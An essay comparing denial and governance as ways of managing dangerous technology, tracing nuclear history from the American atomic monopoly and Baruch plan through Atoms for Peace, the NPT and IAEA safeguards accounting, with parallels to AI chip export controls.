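# Denial and Governance: Two Models for Managing Dangerous Technology, from Nuclear Weapons to AI

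## Two ways to manage a dangerous technology

A state that holds a dangerous technology, and expects other states to want it, can practise denial or governance. Denial means keeping the knowledge secret, forbidding the export of materials and equipment, and imposing sanctions on countries that pursue the technology anyway. Governance means letting the technology spread to some extent under agreed rules, with inspections to check that everyone follows them. Governments have used both on nuclear technology since 1945. The record for artificial intelligence (AI) is much shorter and for most purposes starts in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of the most advanced computer chips.

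Controlling the spread of a technology in peacetime, rather than its use in war, is a fairly recent idea. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, dates it to the atomic bomb. Earlier rules mostly limited what armies did. The Catholic Church tried in the twelfth century to stop Christians using projectile weapons on one another, and the Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited poison gas and expanding bullets. Nuclear technology raised a harder problem because the plants that make fuel for power stations can also make the material for bombs. Specialists call a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses "dual-use", a term that also applies to AI chips and models.

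### What each model acts on

Denial tries to keep a government from getting the materials, machines or know-how for a weapon, though the government may want it as much as ever. Governance tries to influence a country's motives and set terms for using the technology. The country accepts limits because it gets something in return, such as reactors, fuel or some assurance that its neighbours are accepting the same limits. Consent is probably the clearest dividing line between the two models. Sanctions are a somewhat awkward case, since the threat of losing trade or aid also influences a government's motives, but they belong with denial because the state that imposes them does not need the target's agreement.

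The choice between denial and governance also determines who has to cooperate. Denial does not require the target's consent, but it does require the cooperation of other suppliers, since any one of them can sell what the rest refuse to. Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* classifies denial efforts by how much of the supply chain the deniers control and how well they work together. Nuclear export controls rate high on both counts, and the 1990s restrictions on encryption software rate low on both. Controls on supercomputers fall in between, because the deniers held the key technology but buyers could go through countries outside the arrangement. Even a high rating does not guarantee success, since Pakistan and North Korea both built nuclear weapons. American controls on AI chips also depend on the cooperation of other suppliers, in this case Japan, the Netherlands,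 Taiwan and South Korea, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Governance requires the cooperation of the country whose intentions are in doubt, which is harder to get and is needed again for every inspection.

Denial fails when the target finds another seller, smuggles the technology, or learns to make it at home, and being refused gives it a reason to learn. Governance can fail in more ways. A member may cheat undetected, or inspectors may catch the cheating and the other members do nothing. The stronger parties can also go back on their promises, which gives other governments reason to be wary of similar bargains. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, pointed to two examples: the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew Muammar Qaddafi in Libya eight years after he gave up his weapons programmes, and it later left the nuclear deal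 with Iran despite evidence that Iran was complying.

### Four approaches

*The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) divides American practice since the Second World War into four approaches.

In *unilateral access denial*, one country tries on its own to keep a technology from everyone else. The United States did this with the atomic bomb in the late 1940s, shutting out even Britain and Canada, which had helped to build it. Gallagher and colleagues also count sabotage and military attack as unilateral access denial, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

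Under *allies versus adversaries*, a bloc shares technology among its members and withholds it from rivals. The main example is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to communist countries from 1949.

*Suppliers against seekers* unites everyone who can sell a technology, friends or not, against everyone who might misuse it, including the suppliers' allies. In 1974, the Soviet Union joined the United States and five other countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports useful for making nuclear weapons. This can work in the short term if the suppliers stay united, but it divides the world into haves and have-nots, and the have-nots resent it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records the same objection to proposals for a club of advanced AI states.

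*Cooperative management* starts from rules that the recipients of a technology also accept. The rules usually concern responsible use more than access, and they come with some form of transparency. The main example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and opened their nuclear programmes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the nuclear powers promised to help with civil nuclear energy and eventually to disarm. Gallagher and colleagues call this primarily a "demand-side" strategy because it tries to make countries want the bomb less.

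Only cooperative management is governance in the sense used above. The other three rely on secrecy and on denying access to outsiders, who have no say in the rules. They differ in whether the insiders are one country, a bloc, or all the suppliers.

In practice, regimes mix denial and governance. An NPT member that sells nuclear equipment has a duty to assist peaceful programmes and a duty not to help anyone build a bomb, and these can conflict over a single sale. The suppliers therefore set up the Zangger Committee, which drew up a "trigger list" of items that its members would export only to buyers that accepted IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group followed after India tested a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. Alliances also mattered. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States renewed its security guarantees to allies that would forgo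 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. A government that stayed non-nuclear in the late 1970s might have been responding to the treaty, the suppliers or its protector, and quite possibly to all three.

Sharing can even strengthen denial. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Civil programmes attract monitoring, and they leave a country with more to lose from sanctions. But critics whom Trager cites argue that civil assistance led some states to weapons they would otherwise never have built. The two sides disagree about whether the visibility and leverage a supplier gains outweigh the skills and equipment it hands over.

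### The claim that cooperation lasts

Gallagher and colleagues conclude from this history that cooperative management of nuclear technology, though weaker than some governments would have liked, was more successful and more stable than denial. They judge denial "a stopgap solution at best", which slowed determined states but rarely stopped them.

For Cold War evidence, they compare the nuclear regime with COCOM. COCOM held together well during the Korean War, when its members feared a general war with the Soviet Union. After the 1953 armistice, the European members wanted to trade, and the committee cut its list of controlled goods in 1954, 1957 and 1958. The United States kept a longer list, even as allied firms began to make the goods on it. American firms then pressed for exceptions, and the value of those granted for computer exports rose from $1.5 million in all of 1969 to $18.6 million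 in the first half of 1970. Meanwhile, the NPT grew until only India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside it.

This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two regimes differed in too many other ways. COCOM's members were trying to restrict a rival superpower's access to a wide range of commercial goods. The nuclear regime covered a narrow set of materials and machines, and the rival superpower helped enforce it. A denial regime with those advantages might have lasted too. The nuclear regime also always included denial, so its long life can't be credited to governance alone.

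Events since 2023 are also some evidence against the claim. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the NPT's review conference that year ended without consensus. These failures are among states that already have the bomb, or between them and the rest, and don't mean that new states are building one. But the nuclear powers offered disarmament as part of the original bargain, and the other members have noticed how little has followed. Whether cooperation outlasts denial needs to be tested country by country.

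### What there is to withhold

Any control needs a specific target. A country that wants a nuclear weapon must obtain fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) and then build a device that uses it. Obtaining the material is harder than building the device.

The material for a nuclear weapon can be produced by enrichment or reprocessing. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually in halls full of centrifuges. Most power reactors need only a few per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is above 90 per cent, but the same kind of machine can produce both. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one weapon, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* Reprocessing uses a chemical plant to separate plutonium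 from used reactor fuel, where it forms from some of the uranium while the reactor runs. Both kinds of plant need specialised equipment that few countries make, so exporters can refuse to sell it and inspectors can visit the plants that use it.

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, requires chips, data and skilled people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the data through a neural network, a program made of many connected units, and adjust the strengths of the connections when the program makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model for particular uses in post-training, which takes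 less computing power but a lot of skilled labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which record the strength of each connection. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, or release it as an open-weight model for anyone to download. Scholars dispute how well the nuclear comparison serves AI policy, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that it is steering policy off course. One clear difference is that a thief can copy weights without removing the original and make a thousand more copies the same day, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the owner's supply.

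Gallagher and colleagues' rule of thumb is that denial may be feasible for a technology that depends on hardware with few sources, but will probably fail for one that is almost entirely software. Hardware with few sources gives the deniers a chokepoint, a stage of production that few suppliers control. AI depends on both hardware and software. The chips are physical and hard to make, while the weights are expensive to produce but are only a file, which can be copied for almost nothing. Chips still matter after pre-training, because recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so a country with a copied model still needs hardware to get the most out of it.

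### Five questions for every case

A fair comparison between cases as different as Pakistan's centrifuges and China's data centres has to put the same questions to each.

1. **What did the holders of the technology withhold, and what did they share?** Most did some of each, and the mix changed over time.
2. **Who had to cooperate?** For denial this means the other suppliers and their companies. For governance it includes the target.
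3. **How much delay or restraint followed?** Goswami's advice is to measure success against the denier's own aims. A five-year delay is a failure if the aim was permanent exclusion, and may be a success if the aim was to bring a government to the negotiating table.
4. **How did anyone detect cheating, or fail to?** Coalition forces uncovered the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 after IAEA inspectors had failed to, and the agency largely missed the Syrian site that Israel bombed in 2007.
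5. **What side effects came with the policy?** Lost exports and angry allies are common ones. So is a new industry in the country that the policy was supposed to hold back.

### The programmes that nobody started

Delay and restraint are the hardest of these to judge. In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s. There are nine today, although dozens of countries have the money and skill to build a bomb. Supporters of denial and of governance both claim credit for keeping the number down, but much of their best evidence would be programmes that governments never began.

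The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions to judging a traffic law, in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (2019), a set of reviews of a book on American non-proliferation policy. Counting speeding tickets is a poor way to judge the law, because the count leaves out the drivers it deterred from speeding. Similarly, a government that expects painful sanctions may never start a weapons programme. Governments that start one anyway have already decided to accept the sanctions, so sanctions look weak against programmes under way. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions work mostly by deterring governments from starting programmes.

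The effect of treaties is also hard to measure, because countries choose whether to join them. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of countries that may have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Some never wanted the bomb and gave up nothing by signing, some wanted it but signed under pressure, and some joined under leaders whose successors regretted it. All of them have an interest in appearing never to have wanted the bomb. Of 13 quantitative studies, 6 linked the treaty to less proliferation and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

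The best attempt to address this problem is a 2016 study by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, which compared members with non-members that had looked similarly likely to join. They estimated the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. An unmeasured factor would have to be quite strong to reverse this finding. But the factor most likely to be missing is a government's wish for a bomb, which it would keep secret.

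The policies also overlapped. Julia Macdonald, another of the roundtable's reviewers, notes that American sanctions became a serious threat in the mid-1970s, just as the Nuclear Suppliers Group was forming, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

AI policy already faces this problem. A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that three years of tightening chip controls failed to open a lasting gap with Chinese developers, and that the attempt at denial may have sped up the loss of the American lead. That may be right, but the gap might also have closed sooner without the controls, and there is no way to test which is true.

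The remaining approach is detailed history. When a government started a programme and then stopped it, its archives may show what it wanted and why it changed its mind, although even in these cases secrecy often obscures when the work began and ended.

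## The American atomic monopoly and the plan for international ownership, 1945–1953

In 1946 the United States had two policies on the atomic bomb that were hard to reconcile. Congress passed a law to keep nuclear knowledge inside the country, while American diplomats at the United Nations offered to hand the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry to an international body. These policies are among the purest examples of denial and governance, and both were aimed mainly at the Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb.

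### Secrecy, ore and the McMahon Act

The United States kept only part of its atomic knowledge secret. In August 1945, days after Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth report, which explained the basic science of the bomb. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, officials hoped the report would ease pressure from scientists for fuller disclosure and thought it revealed too little to help a rival. They withheld the engineering details of how to run the plants that made fissile material and how to build the weapon.

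General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bomb), also tried to keep uranium away from other countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust to buy up ore. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves's staff gathered information on more than fifty countries, and tens of millions of dollars went through his personal bank account to hide the purchases from Congress. In 1945 Belgium granted the trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, the richest then known.

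In December, Groves (1945) told Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, that the trust's member countries and their partners controlled 97 per cent of uranium output from the countries then producing. But they held only 35 per cent of the large, low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more if cost were no object. Russia and Argentina held the rest. Groves wrote that complete control was impossible, but he doubted that the Soviets could use their own ore unless "costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin did more or less disregard them.

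Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It barred the government from giving any other country, including Britain, the information needed to make fissile material or weapons. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1943 and 1944 to work together during and after the war. In November 1945 Truman accepted "full and effective cooperation" in principle, but the following April he told the British that this covered only basic science. Wu attributes this mainly to the United Nations. Its Charter ruled out secret treaties, and public talks on international control were about to begin. The Act then made it illegal to keep the wartime promises as the British understood them.

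Clement Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb anyway, and tested one off Australia in October 1952. In 1958, the year after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress amended the Act and the two countries resumed close cooperation on weapons. The Act had made Britain's bomb slower and more expensive to build, but hadn't changed Britain's aim. The United States gained little from it, since hardly anyone in Washington feared a British bomb. The one reason for caution was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team and gave Moscow details of the bomb's design. But he did that in 1945, before the Act existed.

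### The Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. In July 1948 the CIA had given mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and it repeated the forecast five days before the test. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had come much closer in 1944, when they expected the American lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

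Very tight Soviet security made any estimate difficult. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, adds that the CIA's analysts were so absorbed in Soviet intentions that nuclear work became a marginal part of their job. The United States did better at detecting the test itself, which it could do without Soviet consent. The Soviets kept quiet about the test, but American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days, and Truman announced the news on 23 September.

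Uranium had been a bottleneck for the Soviet programme. The deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan were remote, and most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948 the mines produced enough for industrial-scale work. An American estimate from July 1949, which the National Security Archive has published, put Soviet stocks of uranium oxide at about 1,325 tons and possibly as much as 2,150. Groves had assumed in 1945 that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons.

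Spies helped the Soviets design their bomb. The first Soviet device yielded about 22 kilotons and may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb, according to Lobner in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test*. Moscow also learned something about the ore purchases from Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington who worked for Soviet intelligence.

### The case against relying on inspection

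In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how international control might operate. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, and including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. Their work, published that March, is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) unanimously rejected the obvious plan of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. Because the technology is dual-use, an inspector at a lawful plant has to work out what the operator means to do with the product. A single enrichment plant in national hands would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They would need to know the technology as well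 as the operators did, and few people with that knowledge would want a job that was mostly policing and auditing. Their presence would constantly call the host country's good faith into question. Governments would still suspect one another, and that suspicion would give them a motive to start secret programmes.

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control all uranium and thorium (a metal that reactors can also turn into bomb material). It would run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine or running small research reactors.

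This would make inspection much simpler. An inspector who found a nationally owned uranium mine would not have to determine its purpose, because the mine itself would be a violation. The Authority would also be developing the technology, so it would attract better scientists than a police force could and be harder to fool. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, make a similar case for considering an international AI monopoly, which they think would need less invasive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty.

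The plan had two weaknesses. It relied partly on "denaturing", which means mixing fissile material with something that spoils it for bombs, so that private operators could safely use it as reactor fuel. That works fairly well for uranium but badly for plutonium. The Authority's plants would also be spread across many countries to keep a strategic balance, and a government could seize the ones on its soil. The consultants accepted that risk because they estimated that the country would then need about a year to make enough weapons to be a serious threat, which would give others time to respond, by war if necessary.

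### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the plan. Baruch thought a year's warning was not enough. His speech of 14 June 1946, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed sanctions as unworkable. Delegates in New York privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

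They had a point, because a vote to punish the Soviet Union by force would have meant war with it, whatever the rules on vetoes. The American delegation pointed out that Article 51 of the Charter already allowed countries to defend themselves collectively against an armed attack without a vote in the Council. The United States had also wanted a veto when the Charter was drafted, because it would not let the Council send American troops into action without its consent. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the United Nations, so it had even more reason to value the veto. Baruch's clause added little to enforcement and gave Moscow an easy reason to reject the plan.

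Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead on 19 June that governments first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, with a system of control to follow. In July he rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his files. But Soviet negotiators would accept only periodic inspections of declared plants and proposed almost nothing for finding secret ones.

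On 30 December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote was not decisive, because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949.

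### The problem of sequence

Even two governments that sincerely wanted to disarm would have had to settle who gave up what first. Under the American plan, the Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and taking control of it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign geologists and give up its own route to a bomb, while the United States kept its weapons and the plants to make more.

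The Soviet plan shifted the risk to the United States, which would destroy its bombs and then negotiate about control with a country that had a much larger army. The Soviets recognised that nothing guaranteed those talks would succeed. Each government was asking the other to trust it in the interim.

One remedy is to break the exchange into small steps, so neither side risks much at once. Acheson's committee insisted on stages, and Groves wanted them as explicit as possible. The consultants added a section on stages unhappily, because they feared it would look like distrust of the Russians.

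But some of the concessions were irreversible. If the Soviet Union let geologists map its uranium, or the United States explained how to make plutonium, cancelling the agreement would not restore the secret. The concessions were also too different to trade evenly, since there was no obvious way to decide how many mines were worth one bomb. Barnard and colleagues assured readers that if the plan collapsed at any point during the transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position on atomic weapons. This was a selling point in Washington, but the Soviets could read it too, because the report was public.

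American negotiators never gave a date or a criterion for the last step, giving up the weapons. The majority on the commission said only that this should happen once the safeguards "provided security for all participating states". Truman had written to Baruch that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world was unable to arm. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official whom Wu quotes, thought that by January 1947 the American army had shrunk so far that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". The United States also tested an atomic bomb at Bikini atoll in July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech, and this probably made agreement harder.

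### Was it a lost chance?

The argument that agreement was possible rests mostly on American mistakes. Wu finds that officials gave very little thought to what the Soviet Union would need to accept the plan. In 1947, for example, the Soviets proposed that the control body could decide some questions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The Americans might have asked which cases, and so moved the argument away from the Security Council veto, but they did not pursue the proposal. Another suggestion is that recognising Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence might have made the Soviets more willing to accept foreign inspectors. Wu notes that this cannot be proved or disproved.

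The Soviet evidence suggests otherwise. Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. According to the Wilson Center, he also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, so it made sense to criticise their plan while offering a reasoned alternative. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

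A recollection made so long afterwards is weak evidence, but the crash programme is harder to dismiss. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from these years, in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, that radical schemes of control can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". That seems a fair description of both governments' support. The plan Baruch presented probably never had a chance. A smaller bargain might have had one, perhaps a limit on American bomb production in return for inspections of declared plants, but the talks never got far enough to test this.

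### How much time denial bought

The monopoly lasted four years, and denial accounts for only part of that time. The Manhattan Project took about three years, so a country starting in 1945 with far fewer resources would have needed several years even with plenty of ore and access to American research.

Acheson's committee roughly estimated that disclosing the information needed for the United Nations talks might shorten a five-year weapons programme by as much as a year. Soviet spies obtained more than that, including the design of a working bomb, so they may have saved more time. But they could not supply uranium or build a reactor, and the Soviet Union did not have its first plutonium production reactor running until 1948. Denial delayed the Soviet bomb by perhaps a year or two, mostly because of the shortage of ore.

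During the monopoly, the United States brought troops home and relied on the bomb to make up for the smaller army. Wu judges that the bomb was too destructive to be much use in the political struggles of those years. It did not stop communist governments from consolidating power in Eastern Europe or the Soviets from blockading Berlin in 1948. American officials also helped rebuild Western Europe and founded NATO in April 1949, though it is unclear how much either depended on the monopoly.

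The United States and the Soviet Union did not reach an agreement on nuclear weapons, which Bush and Conant had thought was the only way to be secure once the American lead was gone. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953. In December 1953 President Eisenhower changed course and proposed sharing civil nuclear technology under international supervision.

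## Atoms for Peace, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspections

Eisenhower set out his plan in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He warned that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn to make nuclear weapons. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to a new international agency, which would put it to use in power stations, medicine and farming. The policy became known as Atoms for Peace.

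Atoms for Peace asked much less of governments than Baruch's plan had. Countries would keep their own mines and plants but accept checks on what they received from abroad. Hatz's *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* describes a grand bargain in which governments accepted oversight and limits on weapons work in return for peaceful technology and expertise. The program was also a Cold War strategy, since the United States was well ahead in the technology and wanted to contain Soviet influence.

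In 1954 Congress rewrote the McMahon Act to allow civil nuclear exports. The United States then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries, mostly through bilateral agreements. The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957, but governments never gave it much fissile material to distribute, and its main work became inspection and technical aid.

American officials expected sharing nuclear technology to bring influence. A National Security Council report of December 1957, which Miller quotes, predicted that American pre-eminence in peaceful uses would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025), a Belfer Center task force report, judges that the early guardrails against misuse were weak in practice. Safeguards covered only items to which a supplier had attached conditions, so a country could run uninspected plants next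 to inspected ones. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had donated for peaceful use.

### The forecasts and the treaty

By the early 1960s most experts expected the bomb to spread widely. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country physically able to make atomic weapons had done so. Kennedy's warning about 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states drew on a secret study that Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, had given him a month earlier. According to Asterisk, McNamara thought eight countries might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

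Two of the eight countries had the bomb by then. China tested one in 1964, and Israel secretly built one in 1967. India tested in 1974, and South Africa later built six weapons and dismantled them. The other four never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, which are among today's nine nuclear-armed states, were not on the list. McNamara was half right about the countries. His larger mistake was to expect many more countries to build weapons soon afterwards, as the cost of a weapon fell to between a half and a fifth of what it had been.

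One reason may be that the forecasts frightened the governments that read them. After China's test, President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, whether the United States should oppose the spread of the bomb everywhere or tolerate it among friends. The committee unanimously recommended opposing it everywhere. The Soviet Union also had reasons to oppose it, above all its fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. The United States dropped a plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, which would have brought West Germans closer to the weapons, and the two governments agreed on a treaty text.

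The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, but on disarmament they promise only to "pursue negotiations in good faith". The other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civil nuclear technology, and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use.

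The treaty requires inspections to check that non-nuclear members keep their promise not to build weapons, but it provides no inspections or deadline for the nuclear members' promise to disarm. It also lets members enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes, so a government can come close to building a bomb without breaking any rule.

The treaty's membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. But France and China stayed out until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also declined to join at first. Asterisk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier".

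The superpowers did much to enforce non-proliferation. The United States protected its allies, and at times threatened to cut off support or abandon them if they sought the bomb. The Soviet Union used its control of reactor fuel to monitor its clients' nuclear programmes. The Belfer Center report even says the superpowers "effectively colluded" to keep the bomb from their friends.

### How inspectors check

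A non-nuclear member starts by declaring to the IAEA its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. It must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, so that inspectors can work out in advance where to measure and where someone might hide a pipe to divert material.

Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a shop does. The operator takes the stock at the start of the period, adds what came in or was produced, and subtracts what went out. That gives the amount that ought to be there. Then the operator measures what is there. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

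MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Fuel at a power reactor comes in assemblies that an inspector can count, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid almost never have a MUF of zero, because instruments are imprecise and powder sticks to equipment.

Inspectors fix seals to containers and point cameras at places such as the pools where used fuel cools, so they can tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. But Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) point out in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that a reprocessing plant has far too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks for cameras and seals to cover.

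During a visit, inspectors compare the plant's books with the government's reports, count and weigh items, and take samples for laboratory analysis. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists tricks to watch for, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant until the inspectors have gone. Honest operators can also restrict what inspectors see. In 2004 Brazil put much of its enrichment plant at Resende behind walls and covers to protect commercial secrets, and agreed to a visit only later that year.

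If a serious discrepancy remains, the IAEA's director general takes it to the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member countries. The Board can find the country in breach of its agreement and report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any permanent member can block either measure with the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove. The IAEA's own penalties are milder. It can cut off its aid, call for the return of materials and equipment it supplied, and suspend the country's rights and privileges as a member.

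The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at the civil plants they choose. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept them only at particular sites. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA found that the safeguarded material in those three countries remained in peaceful use, but this finding does not cover their weapons plants.

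### How much, and how soon

Safeguards are supposed to detect a diversion of nuclear material before the country can turn it into a bomb. The IAEA therefore defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive, and estimates how long it would take to convert each kind of material into metal bomb parts. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the corresponding detection goals.

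| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

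Even if inspectors meet their goal of detecting the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, a well-prepared country could have finished the metal parts for a weapon by then.

The quantities are also disputed. They allow for losses in manufacture, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* warns against reading them as the minimum needed for a weapon. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to roughly 1 and 3 kilograms, about an eighth of their present values. Inspectors already find the present figures hard to meet at the largest plants.

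### Thirty bombs within the margin of error

The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent in the plutonium balance at plants of this type, which at Rokkasho would be 75 kilograms a year. The recorded and measured amounts of plutonium will therefore often differ by tens of kilograms, even if nobody has taken any.

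Inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall should raise the alarm. The IAEA's advisers recommended a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. To get it down to 5 per cent, inspectors must set the threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero, at about 123 kilograms. But a thief who took exactly 123 kilograms would have an even chance of escaping, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the apparent loss as to enlarge it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

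3.29 × 75 kg ≈ 246 kg

That is more than 30 significant quantities. On the same assumptions, if someone took 8 kilograms over the year, the chance of the alarm going off would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if nothing were taken.

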